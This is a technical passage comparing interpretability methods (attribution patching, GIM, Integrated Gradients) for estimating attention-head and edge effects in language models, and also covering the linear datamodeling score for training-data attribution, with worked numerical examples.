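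Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset, though the counts also depend on thresholds they chose to get a countable set. When they ablated the two largest attention scores together in these cases, the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two single effects.

GIM also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, Q = 4X and K = 5X, so QK = 20X². At X = 3, the product is 180 and the gradient is 120. Reducing X to zero changes the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, so halving it gives the right answer. But halving is wrong for small changes. Reducing X from 3 to 2.9 changes the product by 11.8, while the ordinary estimate is 12 and the halved estimate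 is 6.

Patching one head often changes only a small part of the input to later layers, so this correction may itself cause errors in single-head scores. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects Q and K to different degrees.

Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a significantly larger error than attribution patching for the five strongest heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2, the error was 54.7 per cent for GIM and 18.1 per cent for attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where GIM had the smaller error, at 41.4 per cent compared with 44.1 per cent. The reference was the effect of patching one head, as in the comparisons of top-k overlap.

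Yet in a separate test with 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent (interval 1.9 to 3.3). Most heads have small effects, so the median mainly reflects those heads. GIM may improve the estimates for them while making the estimates for the strongest heads worse. In the same model, GIM had a larger error on the top five heads than attribution patching did on IOI, Greater-Than and factual completion.

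On MIB, GIM has the better results. The table shows the CPR for edges in six settings, with the first three methods from Zhang and Wang and GIM from Edin and colleagues:

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Integrated Gradients on inputs | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
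| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The studies are comparable because their results for the first two methods differ by less than 0.1, except for attribution patching on science questions, where Edin and colleagues report 1.08.

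Accuracy for edges and accuracy for components are different goals, as Zhang and Wang say in explaining the conflict, but edges are not the main issue. Their five-step correction estimates the effects of single edges. It has a higher CPR than attribution patching in all six settings, and a lower CMD than both attribution patching and Integrated Gradients in five of them. More accurate estimates of single effects therefore tend to produce better circuits, even if they don't give the highest CPR.

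GIM also leads on only one of the two measures, CPR. Its average CPR over 11 settings is 2.13, so its circuits strongly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. On CMD, which is better for circuits that match the model, Edin and colleagues found GIM only comparable to Integrated Gradients. They suggest that GIM is better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones, since they kept the signs of the edge scores for CPR and dropped them for CMD. This makes GIM a good choice for finding what promotes a behaviour, but there is less evidence that it describes everything the model does more faithfully.

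### Ranking groups of training examples

Researchers who study training data face the same problem. Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributes to a model's output on some test input. A common check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which evaluates groups of examples:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for example with half of the examples in each.
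2. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This sum is the predicted output.
3. Train a new model on each subset and record its actual output on the test input.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets.

The ranks in this correlation belong to subsets, not to training examples. Suppose there are four training examples, of which 1 and 2 are near-copies. The output is 3 if the training set includes at least one of the copies, plus 1 if it includes example 3, and example 4 has no effect. Removing one example at a time from the full set lowers the output by 0, 0, 1 and 0. The table compares these exact effects with an alternative method whose scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0:

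| Training subset | Actual output | Sum of exact single effects | Sum of alternative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact single effects have an LDS of only 0.32, while the alternative scores reach 0.74. Spearman correlation with the exact effects across the four examples gives the opposite order, with 1 for the exact effects themselves and 0.33 for the alternative scores. No set of additive scores could reach an LDS of 1 here, because the value of one copy depends on whether the other is present.

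Ranking groups gives different results from ranking components even when effects add up. If effects add up and all subsets have the same size, the Pearson correlation across all possible subsets equals the correlation across individual components. For the ten heads A to J, this would be 0.99 for Method 1 and 0.48 for Method 2. The Spearman correlations across heads favoured Method 2 instead, at 0.93 against 0.32 for Method 1. Misordering the weak heads hardly affects the sums, but missing head A's contribution affects every subset that includes it.

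The LDS takes a lot of compute because every subset requires retraining the model. With 100 subsets and five training runs for each, the analyst has to train 500 models. If each sees half of the data, this takes about as much compute as 250 full training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model. The result is also imprecise for a single test input. By the usual approximation, an LDS of 0.30 over 100 subsets has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. Averaging over many test inputs helps, but the errors for different inputs are not independent because the inputs share the same retrained models.

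The repeated runs are necessary because two models trained on the same subset give different outputs if their starting weights or the order of the data differ. Suppose the choice of subset accounts for only a quarter of the variance in outputs from single runs. Even scores that predict each subset's expected output perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.50 with those outputs. Averaging five runs per subset would raise that correlation to about 0.79. A low LDS may therefore reflect noisy retraining rather than poor scores, and comparing LDS values between studies requires knowing how many runs each averaged.

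Random halves of the training set can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If the set contains ten near-copies of an example, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws. With 100 subsets, the analyst will probably never see the effect of removing all ten. Subsets of half the data are also a poor guide to the effect of removing a few examples, because each example may matter more when the training set is much smaller.

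The same idea takes much less compute for components inside a model, since patching a group of heads requires no retraining. The analyst can patch 1,000 random groups in 1,000 forward passes per prompt pair and correlate the measured changes with the summed scores. The analyst could also reuse the random sets that Kramár and colleagues patch to bound missed effects, although sets that include only 1 per cent of components rarely contain both members of a redundant pair.

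### When single effects are the right reference

The examples of redundancy do not count against attribution patching as a way to predict activation patching. If either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so the correct score is zero. A method that gave both heads a high score would mispredict that intervention. Someone who screens heads to patch them one at a time, or who plans to edit a single head, needs this prediction.

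Edin and colleagues accept this point for their own method. They think the choice between estimating single and joint effects depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores at once, and they concede that this may be false for some inputs, models and interventions.

A zero effect from intervening on a single head does not show that the model doesn't use that head. That claim requires evidence about groups of heads, which a score for single interventions can't provide, however accurate it is. Such a score also can't show that a set of high-scoring heads is sufficient for the behaviour. To test that, the analyst has to keep those heads and corrupt the rest.

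If an analyst plans to disable five heads together, patching all five at once takes only one extra forward pass per prompt pair. Testing every pair among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 forward passes per prompt pair, so a search for unknown redundancy needs a shortlist. A shortlist based only on single-head effects would leave out the redundant heads, which is a good reason to include heads that have a large effect when restored but not when corrupted.
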